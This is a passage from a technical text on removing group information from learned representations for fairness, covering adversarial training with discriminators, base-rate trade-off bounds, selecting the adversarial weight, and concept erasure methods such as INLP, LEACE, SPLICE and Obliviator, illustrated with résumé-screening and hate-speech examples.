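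The guarantee covers only decisions made from the representation alone. A screener that also uses a postcode from a separate field can reintroduce group information. If the discriminator predicts frequency, the guarantee covers equal shortlisting rates for rare and common names, not for social groups.

The parity gap also depends on who applies. Suppose the representation records only whether someone has more than five years' experience, and half of each group in the training data had that much. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have it in the next pool of applicants, a screener that shortlists everyone who does will have a parity gap of 20 points. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no fixed representation that permits a non-trivial decision can guarantee parity when the population may change.

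Removing group information from a representation does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups, even in a fixed population. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group are qualified. The screener shortlists exactly the 50 qualified people in A and 50 people at random in B. Its representation could be just the yes-or-no decision, which reveals nothing about an applicant's group because the shortlisting rates are equal. Yet every decision about A is correct, while about half of the decisions about B are wrong.

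This example is balanced in the same way as the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used. Their proof that zero leakage gives equal opportunity on such data therefore needs the further condition that the representation is independent of the group among people with the same task label.

### Leakage without a disparity

A representation can leak group membership without affecting decisions. For example, it might consist of one number for skill and one for group, with the task head giving the group number a weight of zero. An attacker could then identify the group perfectly, even though deleting the group number would not change any decision.

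Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether leakage and disparities are correlated. They compared methods that remove group information, methods that adjust the training data or the loss to equalise performance, and a method that explicitly uses group information to make its predictions fairer. On tweet sentiment and occupation prediction, they found no correlation between leakage and the gap between groups in true positive rate (the share of a group's positive cases that the model classifies correctly). They compared so few methods that a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the result fits the earlier findings for diverse discriminators, which made decisions much fairer while barely reducing leakage from the hidden layer.

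### The minimum cost when qualification rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates, and let $r$ be the shortlisting rate, which parity makes the same for both groups. If 60 of 100 people are qualified and the screener shortlists 50, it must make at least 10 mistakes, because each mistake changes the number shortlisted by only one. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and $r$. The distance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ can't exceed the distance from $p_0$ to $r$ plus the distance from $r$ to $p_1$, so

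$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - r| + |r - p_1| \;\le\; \text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1$$

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the errors sum to at least 0.2. The table shows the fewest errors possible at different shortlisting rates.

| Shortlisting rate | Minimum error, group A (base rate 0.6) | Minimum error, group B (base rate 0.4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
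| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At least one group must have an error rate of 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't determine which group, but ordinary training tends to put more of the error on the smaller one. If A has 900 applicants and B has 100, a shortlisting rate of 0.6 gives an overall error of 2%, compared with 18% at a rate of 0.4. A model trained to minimise overall error would therefore shortlist at a rate of 0.6 and make all 20 of its mistakes on group B.

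If parity holds only approximately, the minimum sum of the errors falls by the size of the remaining gap. With a parity gap of 0.05, the errors in the example must sum to at least 0.15. Requiring equal error rates instead of parity avoids the conflict because a perfect predictor has equal error rates whatever the base rates are, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out.

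The bound is zero when the base rates are equal, but removing group information can still reduce task performance. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the résumés contain better evidence about people in A. The screener flags 50 people in each group as promising, of whom 45 are qualified in A and 35 in B. If an employer with 50 places can see how strong the evidence is, they take all 50 from A and get 45 qualified people. A representation that hides the group must also hide the strength of the evidence, since it differs between the groups. The employer then picks at random from the 100 flagged people and gets about 40 who are qualified. Many people would gladly accept that loss, because the first shortlist contains nobody from B. Poor training can reduce performance further, for example when λ is so high that the encoder discards useful information.

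### The bound and a real sweep

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They varied the adversarial weight. The table gives their results in percentage points, with each group's error calculated from the sum and difference they report.

| Adversarial weight | Parity gap | Men's error | Women's error | Sum of errors |
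|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 18.9 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 36.0 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the parity gap and added only 2 points to the sum of errors. The lower bound on that sum rose much more, from 0.8 points to 16.5. This model was already making far more errors than the minimum, so training could change who received a positive prediction without adding many errors. The difference in base rates is therefore a poor predictor of how much removing group information will increase an imperfect model's errors.

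Going from 5 to 50 cut the parity gap by only another 0.4 points but added 6.5 to the sum of errors. At 50, the model did worse on women than a rule that predicted a low income for everyone, which would misclassify 11.3% of women.

The difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 points without a discriminator to 11.2 at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon prove that removing group information leads to equal error rates when the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. Predicting income from census records probably meets neither condition very well.

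### A discriminator that also sees the correct label

When base rates differ between groups, an ordinary discriminator penalises even a model that screens everyone correctly. If 60 of 100 people in group A are qualified and 40 of 100 in group B, a discriminator that sees only the correct labels can predict A for qualified people and B for the others. It will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reversing the discriminator's gradient then pushes the encoder away from the correct labels.

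*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* avoids this by giving the discriminator the correct label as well. In the example, the discriminator can now reach 60% from the label alone, so the perfect representation adds nothing and the encoder has no reason to change it. Removal is complete when the best discriminator's loss equals $H(G \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once the label is known. Then

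$$P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) = P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for each label } y$$

This is equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity. An ordinary attacker will still find leakage in a model that satisfies it (10 points in the example). An audit of such a model should therefore also give the attacker the correct label and compare its accuracy with that of guessing from the label alone.

The discriminator needs the label only during training. In the published design, one small network transforms the representation in the same way for every text, and another transforms it in a way that depends on the text's label. The discriminator takes the sum of the two outputs as input, so it can use different signs of gender for nurses' biographies than for surgeons'.

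Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested this on the sentiment tweets from their work on diverse discriminators, again hiding race. They also tested it on biographies, where the task was to predict one of 28 occupations and the groups combined gender with economic status. As before, they froze the encoders. They tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000, with five seeds for each setting. For each method, they chose the model with the smallest gap among those that lost no more than 5 points of accuracy on validation data. The table shows the results on test data.

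| Training | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 72.3% | 38.8 | 81.5% | 44.5 |
| Ordinary discriminator | 68.1% | 7.1 | 77.2% | 38.0 |
| Label-conditioned discriminator | 70.3% | 4.8 | 77.6% | 36.3 |
| Several diverse discriminators | 71.9% | 5.3 | 78.1% | 37.4 |
| Several diverse, label-conditioned | 72.4% | 4.1 | 77.5% | 36.3 |

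The gap combines differences in true positive rates across all the task labels. Because it sums over groups, the figures for the biographies, which have four groups, are not comparable with those for the tweets, which have two.

Conditioning on the label reduced the gap in every comparison, but only slightly. On biographies, the reduction with a single discriminator was 1.7 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds, which was more than 2. On tweets, the larger benefit may have been stability, since the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.1 points for the ordinary discriminator and 0.5 for the label-conditioned one. A single failed run may explain the ordinary discriminator's low accuracy, because four runs at about 72.6% and one stuck at 50% would give almost exactly its mean and standard deviation.

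Extra parameters don't seem to explain the improvement, since training with an ordinary discriminator that had more parameters left larger gaps on both datasets than training with the label-conditioned one. Appending the label to the discriminator's input helped little on tweets and gave a larger gap on biographies, 40.1 points. Using a separate discriminator for each label gave a smaller gap on biographies, 34.5 points, but was less stable on tweets.

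None of these methods came close to closing the gap between groups on the biographies, and all the adversarial ones lost at least 3 points of accuracy. Resampling the training data alone gave a gap of 38.2 points and an accuracy of 80.6%, so an ordinary discriminator would be hard to justify on this task.

### A recruitment test with biased scores

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested gradient reversal on 24,000 synthetic résumés. Each had a short biography, facts such as education and experience, and two suitability scores, one unbiased and one biased against women. They trained only on the biased scores, as an employer with prejudiced records would have to, and kept the unbiased ones for evaluation.

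They computed vectors for the biographies with nine embedding models, from older word embeddings to two of OpenAI's. A classifier could predict gender with 97% to more than 99% accuracy from the original biographies together with the other facts. After scrubbing, which removed names, pronouns and titles, it still reached 75% to 80%.

To choose among settings, the researchers measured prediction error and the divergence between the score distributions of men and women. The Pareto front consists of the settings for which no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. From this front, they chose the setting with the smallest divergence among those whose error was within a fixed tolerance of the error they got when they selected on error alone. The tolerance was 30% for the original biographies and 10% for the scrubbed ones.

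The next table shows the results averaged over the nine embedding models. The "best" men and women are those among the top 100 applicants by unbiased score, and they count as found if the model also ranks them in its own top 100. The ratio is the number of people of the less common gender in the model's top 100 divided by the number of people of the more common gender.

| Biographies and training | Ratio in top 100 | Best men found | Best women found | Difference |
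|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no discriminator | 0.28 | 93% | 40% | 54 points |
| Original, with discriminator | 0.55 | 91% | 61% | 31 points |
| Scrubbed, no discriminator | 0.75 | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Scrubbed, with discriminator | 0.76 | 88% | 69% | 19 points |

On the original biographies, the discriminator narrowed the difference for all nine embedding models, mostly by finding more of the best women. But scrubbing the text without using a discriminator worked better. Adding a discriminator after scrubbing narrowed the difference for five models and widened it for four.

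In the bottom two rows, adding the discriminator after scrubbing widened the average gap from 16 points to 19, but the models also found more of the best men and more of the best women. Comparing only the gaps would therefore favor the version without the discriminator, even though it was worse for both groups.

The percentages imply only 49 men and 51 women in the true top 100, so a change of 2 points is one person. The study also doesn't report how much gender information a new attacker could recover after adversarial training, so it isn't clear how much was left.

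The measured effect on task performance also needs careful interpretation. With the original biographies, average prediction error fell from 0.057 to 0.039 when the discriminator was added, but this error was measured against the biased scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys note that a slightly higher error can be preferable, since a model that ignores gender should disagree with scores that depend on it. The same caution applies to the base-rate bound. If prejudice lowered one group's labels, part of the performance lost to parity comes from no longer reproducing that prejudice.

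### A hate-speech test with little benefit

Iftimie and Zinn (2020) got less encouraging results in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, which is dated December 2020 but appeared online in January 2025. Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English more often than other harmless tweets, partly because the people who labelled the training data did the same. Iftimie and Zinn trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to classify tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. A separate classifier had labelled each tweet's dialect as African American or White-aligned.

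The experiments used gradient reversal and an alternating method that pushed the discriminator's predictions towards 50%. There were two training sets, each with equal numbers of tweets from each dialect. One kept the original mix of labels, in which more of the African American English tweets were labeled abusive, and the other had the same mix of labels for both dialects. The table shows the share of each dialect's tweets that the model wrongly labeled abusive or hateful, including abusive tweets labeled hateful and hateful tweets labeled abusive.

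| Label mix and training | African American English | White-aligned English | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, no discriminator | 11.6% | 5.3% | 6.3 points | 80.1% |
| Original mix, alternating | 11.4% | 5.0% | 6.4 points | 81.4% |
| Original mix, gradient reversal | 10.8% | 4.7% | 6.1 points | 80.8% |
| Same mix, no discriminator | 12.2% | 7.2% | 5.0 points | 77.7% |
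| Same mix, alternating | 13.0% | 10.5% | 2.5 points | 77.0% |
| Same mix, gradient reversal | 12.0% | 8.9% | 3.1 points | 74.9% |

(Iftimie and Zinn call these false positive rates. In their two-class version, though, they add up with accuracy to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all tweets.)

Neither method had much effect on the gap in mistaken flags between the two groups with the original mix of labels. When both groups had the same mix, the methods narrowed the gap, but almost entirely by mistakenly flagging more White-aligned tweets. Gradient reversal barely reduced mistaken flags for users of African American English, and the alternating method slightly increased them. The gap no longer narrowed when Iftimie and Zinn reduced the task to two classes.

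The paper treats the discriminator's low accuracy on dialect, mostly below 35%, as a sign that the methods were working. But chance is 50% with two dialects, so accuracy this low suggests the inverted predictions described earlier. In three of the four adversarial models trained on all four classes, the discriminator's balanced accuracy was 26% to 28%, so reversing its answers would give 72% to 74%. In the fourth, which used the alternating method with the same mix of labels, balanced accuracy was 47%. That model also had the smallest difference in the table. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect if dialect information has to be removed before decisions change.

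### Choosing λ

A single value of λ gives one point on the trade-off curve, which says little about what other values would have achieved. A better procedure has five steps:

1. Train models with several values of λ, spaced by a constant factor, and include λ = 0 with the same added layers. Use at least five seeds for each and keep the individual results, because an average can conceal a failed run.
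2. On validation data, plot the task score against the disparity, and separately against the leakage that new attackers find.
3. Discard dominated settings.
4. Choose among the rest with a rule fixed in advance.
5. Run the chosen setting on test data once, and report the results for each group within each frequency band.

The experiments with label-conditioned discriminators and competing methods took about 300 GPU-hours on the tweets alone, even with a frozen encoder.

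A sweep in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* shows how dominated settings arise. The disparity in that paper is a difference between groups in how well the words that influenced a hate-speech classifier match the words human annotators marked, not a difference in the classifier's decisions.

| λ | Macro-F1 (task score) | Explanation gap |
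|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.738 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 0.024 |

The setting λ = 0.5 dominates 0.1 and 0.3, so the choice is between 0.5 and 1.0. Adversarial training can improve the task score at low weights, as it did in FRAGE, so it is worth checking whether λ = 0 is also dominated. But differences of 0.001 in F1 are probably noise, and the choice among the first three settings depends on the gap.

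The rule matters as much as the sweep. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, compared four methods on the biographies under seven selection rules, such as "highest accuracy" and "smallest gap within 10 points of the original accuracy". They scored each chosen model by its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + (1-\text{fairness})^2}$$

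Here fairness is one minus the gap. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the results can make almost any of them win. Han and colleagues also propose comparing the areas under the whole trade-off curves. This is a useful way to compare methods without choosing a single model, but an employer still has to choose one to deploy.

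In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) train a network to produce the whole Pareto front because, they argue, people often don't know which trade-off they want until they see the options. People can study the front on validation data and still fix the rule for choosing a trade-off before looking at the test results.

Testing on separate data also shows when a model did well on the validation data by chance. With diverse label-conditioned discriminators, raising the tolerance for lost accuracy from 5 points to 10 led to the selection of the model that looked fairest on the validation data. On the test tweets, however, its gap was slightly larger (4.3 points instead of 4.1), and its accuracy was 64.2% instead of 72.4%.

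### A worked choice

The figures below are invented. They show a résumé screener's results on validation data, averaged over five seeds. The gap is the difference between groups A and B in the share of qualified applicants that the screener shortlists.

| λ | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Leakage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 12.0 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 84.2% | 10.5 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 83.4% | 6.0 | 9 |
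| 1 | 82.6% | 3.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 3.8 | 2 |

On accuracy and gap, λ = 0.1 dominates λ = 0, and λ = 1 dominates λ = 3. The highest λ would be worth considering only if low leakage were a goal in itself. If the rule is to choose the smallest gap among settings within 2 points of the original accuracy, the choice is λ = 1, which reduces the gap by three-quarters and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

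That looks like a good result. The next table divides the same qualified applicants by group and by how common their names are.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted at λ = 0 | Shortlisted at λ = 0.3 | Shortlisted at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, common names | 900 | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| Group A, rare names | 100 | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| Group B, common names | 700 | 73% | 77% | 77% |
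| Group B, rare names | 300 | 63% | 67% | 57% |
| All of group A | 1,000 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| All of group B | 1,000 | 70% | 74% | 71% |

At λ = 1, the gap closed mainly because the screener shortlisted 80 fewer qualified people in A. Group B gained only 10 places overall. Within B, 28 more people with common names made the shortlist and 18 fewer with rare names did. Qualified people in B with rare names already had the lowest chance of being shortlisted, and the treatment reduced it from 63% to 57%, a drop that can't be seen in the average for B or the overall gap.

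With 5,000 applicants, the 1.4-point fall in accuracy means 70 more wrong decisions, all of them rejections of qualified applicants. At λ = 0.3, there are 30 more wrong decisions than before. The screener finds 20 more qualified applicants but also shortlists 50 more unqualified ones. The gap is 6 points instead of 3, but both bands of B gain and no cell loses more than 2 points.

A rule that also capped losses, for instance at 3 points for any group in any frequency band, would have selected λ = 0.3. It makes sense to include such a cap from the start when a method is meant to help people with rare names. The smallest cell must then have enough people to detect a loss of that size, and in group A's rare band, which has only 100 qualified applicants, a 3-point loss is three people.

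## Choosing between adversarial training and other removal methods

Varying λ only compares different strengths of adversarial training. Other methods also remove a chosen attribute from representations, which researchers call concept erasure. Most work on the vectors of a trained model and don't require balancing two networks. They are usually better when the language model is frozen, and some now compete with adversarial training even when it isn't.

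### Linear erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). An engineer trains a linear classifier to predict the group, then removes each vector's component along the classifier's weights. That classifier can no longer tell the groups apart, but others may, because several directions can each capture part of the difference. The engineer therefore repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until new classifiers do no better than chance. With two groups, each round removes one dimension.

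*Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each round of INLP shortens the vectors, which eventually shrink to zero. Repeated rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' mean vectors. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. INLP got better WEAT scores, but those are weak evidence of bias, for the reasons given earlier.

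*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's mean vector. If all groups share that mean, the classifier can do no better than giving everyone the output it gives the mean, which is a constant guess.

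Many projections equalise the means. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two groups, let $d$ be the difference between their mean vectors, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

The computation requires no training. It rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, removes one direction, and undoes the rescaling. It needs group labels only for fitting.

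### A projection by hand

Suppose four applicants each have a representation made of two numbers. In group A, the first number is 2 more than the second, and in group B it is 2 less.

| Applicant | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A, second | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| B, first | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
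| B, second | (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The classifier with the widest margin has weights (1, −1). After INLP removes that direction, the group means are still (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a new classifier correctly predicts the group of three of the four applicants. A second round moves every applicant to (0, 0), which removes the group information along with all other information.

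The group means start at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so $d = (4, 0)$. Mean projection sets the first number to zero. For LEACE, the overall mean is zero and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d = 4$$

The formula therefore subtracts $x_1 - x_2$ from the first number. This difference is exactly the amount added for each group (2 for group A and −2 for group B), so LEACE leaves the rest of the first number unchanged.

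This example is unusually favourable because the two groups end up with identical vectors. In general, LEACE equalises only the means. Suppose group A's scores are −1, −1 and 2, and group B's are 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but a screener that shortlists everyone above zero would take one in three from A and two in three from B. *LEACE* proves a kind of parity for linear classifiers, but it concerns average scores, so a cut-off can still produce unequal shortlists. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the projection.

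### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE does not use the task label, so if the group and the task label are correlated, the direction it removes may also carry information about the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition, that the covariance between the vectors and the task label must not change. Its method, SPLICE, makes the smallest change that meets both conditions and, like LEACE, has a closed-form solution. No solution exists if the direction to erase and the direction to keep are the same.

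Suppose that both applicants from A and the first applicant from B are qualified. The covariance of the two numbers with qualification is (0.75, 0.25), and LEACE reduces it to (0.25, 0.25). SPLICE keeps it at (0.75, 0.25) by mapping each vector to $(3x_2, x_2)$. This requires moving the second applicant in A from (1, −1) to (−3, −1), and the mean squared change is 8, twice that of LEACE.

Both results depend only on $x_2$, so they contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all projections that erase the same directions lead to the same predictions if engineers retrain a linear task head without regularisation. SPLICE can help only when the head stays frozen or its training penalises large weights.

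The test of the frozen case used Llama models, which continued phrases such as "the plumber wanted that". The aim was to erase gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Each figure below is the factor by which a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype, original | Stereotype, SPLICE | Factual, original | Factual, LEACE | Factual, SPLICE |
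|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. But with SPLICE the effect was larger than the original in two models and almost a third smaller in the other, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

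A removal method can equalise group means overall or only within each task label. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and the group means are equal among qualified people and equal among unqualified people. The overall group means still differ, by 0.2 times the difference between the qualified and unqualified means. Equalising those too would mean removing the linear task signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this conflict in general and proposes a version of LEACE that equalises means only within each task label, much as the label-conditioned discriminator does. On embeddings of chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost.

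### Removing frequency components

Mu and Viswanath's method, from *All-but-the-Top* (2017), needs no labels. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method subtracts the mean vector μ and then removes the top $k$ of these directions, $u_1$ to $u_k$:

$$v' = v - \mu - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_i^\top (v-\mu)\big)\, u_i$$

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) links the removal of leading components to word frequency. If those components mostly encode how common a word is, the vector that remains without them should better reflect the word's meaning. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same steps to vectors from contextual models.

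The method takes very little computation, but it removes whatever varies most, which may or may not be frequency. For the four applicants above, the top component is (0.97, 0.23), 13 degrees from the direction that separates the group means. Removing it leaves one number for each person, 0.28 and −1.20 for group A and 1.20 and −0.28 for group B. A cut-off at 0.5 still puts three of the four in the correct group.

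Ordinary "hard" debiasing estimates a gender direction in word embeddings from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removes it. If the words in a pair also differ in frequency, the estimated direction mixes gender with frequency. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes frequency components first and then the gender direction. It reduced gender bias more than the methods it was compared with while preserving the quality of the embeddings.

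The same mixing would affect names, since name frequency also differs between groups. Engineers who have name counts could address this more directly with LEACE. Its formula accepts several numerical labels at once, so they could erase group and the logarithm of the count together. On the vectors used to fit LEACE, no linear regression could then predict the log count better than guessing the average would.

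### Obliviator

None of these projections stops a nonlinear attacker. Suppose that after erasure two people in group A are at −1 and 1, and two in group B are both at 0. The groups have equal means, but an attacker that measures distance from zero can identify everyone's group. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method for removing this kind of nonlinear dependence too.

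They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. With $K$ as the table of similarities between $n$ people's representations and $L$ as the table for their group labels,

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. If there are two equal groups, and the label similarity is 1 within a group and 0 across groups, the formula reduces to a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average across them. In the example, with similarity $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, those averages are 0.75 and 0.37 (counting each person's similarity to themselves), so the HSIC is about 0.097. With suitable kernels, its value over a whole population is zero only if the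 representation and the group are independent. HSIC also doesn't require training a discriminator, which can become outdated as the representation changes.

Obliviator leaves the language model alone and repeats two steps on its vectors:

1. A small network with one hidden layer produces a new representation $Z$. It trains to lower

$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_x \text{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i \text{HSIC}(Z,X^i) - \tau_y \text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

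where $S$ is the group, $X$ the original vector, $X^i$ the input to this round and $Y$ the task label. The last term drops out if there are no task labels.

2. An eigenvalue problem finds functions of $Z$ that correlate strongly with $X$, $X^i$ and $Y$ but not with the group. Their values become the input to the next round.

The repetition matters because when the researchers trained a single network without the second step, accuracy on gender fell, levelled off and began to oscillate. In one such test, neural attackers stayed at chance while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, reached about 80%. Once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. An audit that uses only neural attackers on large vectors could easily miss the remaining gender information.

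The comparison included INLP, adversarial scrubbing and three nonlinear methods. The next table shows how far above chance a nonlinear attacker's accuracy remained after the best of these methods was applied. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

| Task and hidden attribute | Fine-tuned BERT, with task labels | Frozen BERT, without task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions, race | 12 points | 12 points |
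| Sentiment, race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies, gender | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to near chance in every case. On the two tweet tasks with task labels, it did so with little loss of task accuracy.

The trade-off also varied with the language model. On the biographies, it was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, but better for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. For DeepSeek with task labels, Akbari and colleagues describe only a mild loss of accuracy at complete removal. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. This can only be partly right, because the base-rate bound still applies when men and women hold different jobs.

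Removal lowered sentiment accuracy much more when the data was skewed. The table below shows sentiment accuracy on tweets as Obliviator removes information about race without using task labels. In the 80% column, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African American English.

| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% (no skew) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
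| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

On unskewed data, nearly complete removal lowered accuracy by less than a point and cut the parity gap from 10.8 points to 2.4. At 80% skew, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and cut the gap from 37.5 to 6.7. The gap was already down to 2.0 points when the attacker's accuracy was 65%, so the last stage of removal lowered accuracy by 6 points without improving parity. The gap in true positive rates ended at 9 to 11 points at every level of skew, so on the unskewed data equal opportunity improved much less than parity did.

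The fairness results were better elsewhere. On the mention task, the parity gap fell from 21.9 points to 0.6 and the true positive gap from 21.1 to 4.2. On biographies, the true positive gap fell from 15.7 to 4.6 for BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 for DeepSeek.

Complete removal with Obliviator is slow. For fine-tuned BERT with task labels, it took 98 minutes on one GPU, and 93 of those were spent lowering the gender attacker's accuracy from 63% to chance. There is also no proof that Obliviator's training reaches independence, and Akbari and colleagues did not test it with noisy group labels, although labels inferred from names are usually noisy.

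### An autoencoder with conditions for a guarantee

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced most of this machinery in October 2026. An encoder turns each vector $X$ into a code $Z$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code and the group label $C$. Since the decoder gets the group separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The loss has two terms:

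$$L = \lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(Z, C)$$

Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The vector is fully determined by the group and some remaining content, and different combinations always give different vectors.
2. That content is independent of the group.
3. The decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly.
4. The code is independent of the group in the whole population.

The code then contains as much information about the vector as any group-independent code can. The argument rests on an identity that holds whenever the code is independent of the group:

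$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C)$$

Perfect rebuilding makes the last term zero, and the first doesn't depend on the encoder.

Any method that met the fourth condition, including adversarial training, would block all attackers, but the theorem doesn't show that training will meet it. The theorem does show that nothing else need be lost, but the second condition fails whenever qualification rates differ between groups. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues steadily strengthened the link between group and content. The attacker stayed at chance, but the code lost more and more of the linked content.

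The next table gives profession accuracy on the biographies at matched levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder doesn't use these labels.

| Language model | Gender attacker | Autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
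| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Without removal, profession accuracy was 80.5% for BERT and 84.8% for DeepSeek, so the autoencoder lost 6 to 9 points on these models. Obliviator's loss on DeepSeek looks substantial in this comparison. The figures for every method come from the best of five seeds, so they are all somewhat optimistic. On tweet sentiment, at a parity gap of about 3 points, the autoencoder kept 69% accuracy and Obliviator kept 60% to 67%. The autoencoder was also faster, taking about 9 minutes on the BERT biographies, compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator on the same type of GPU.

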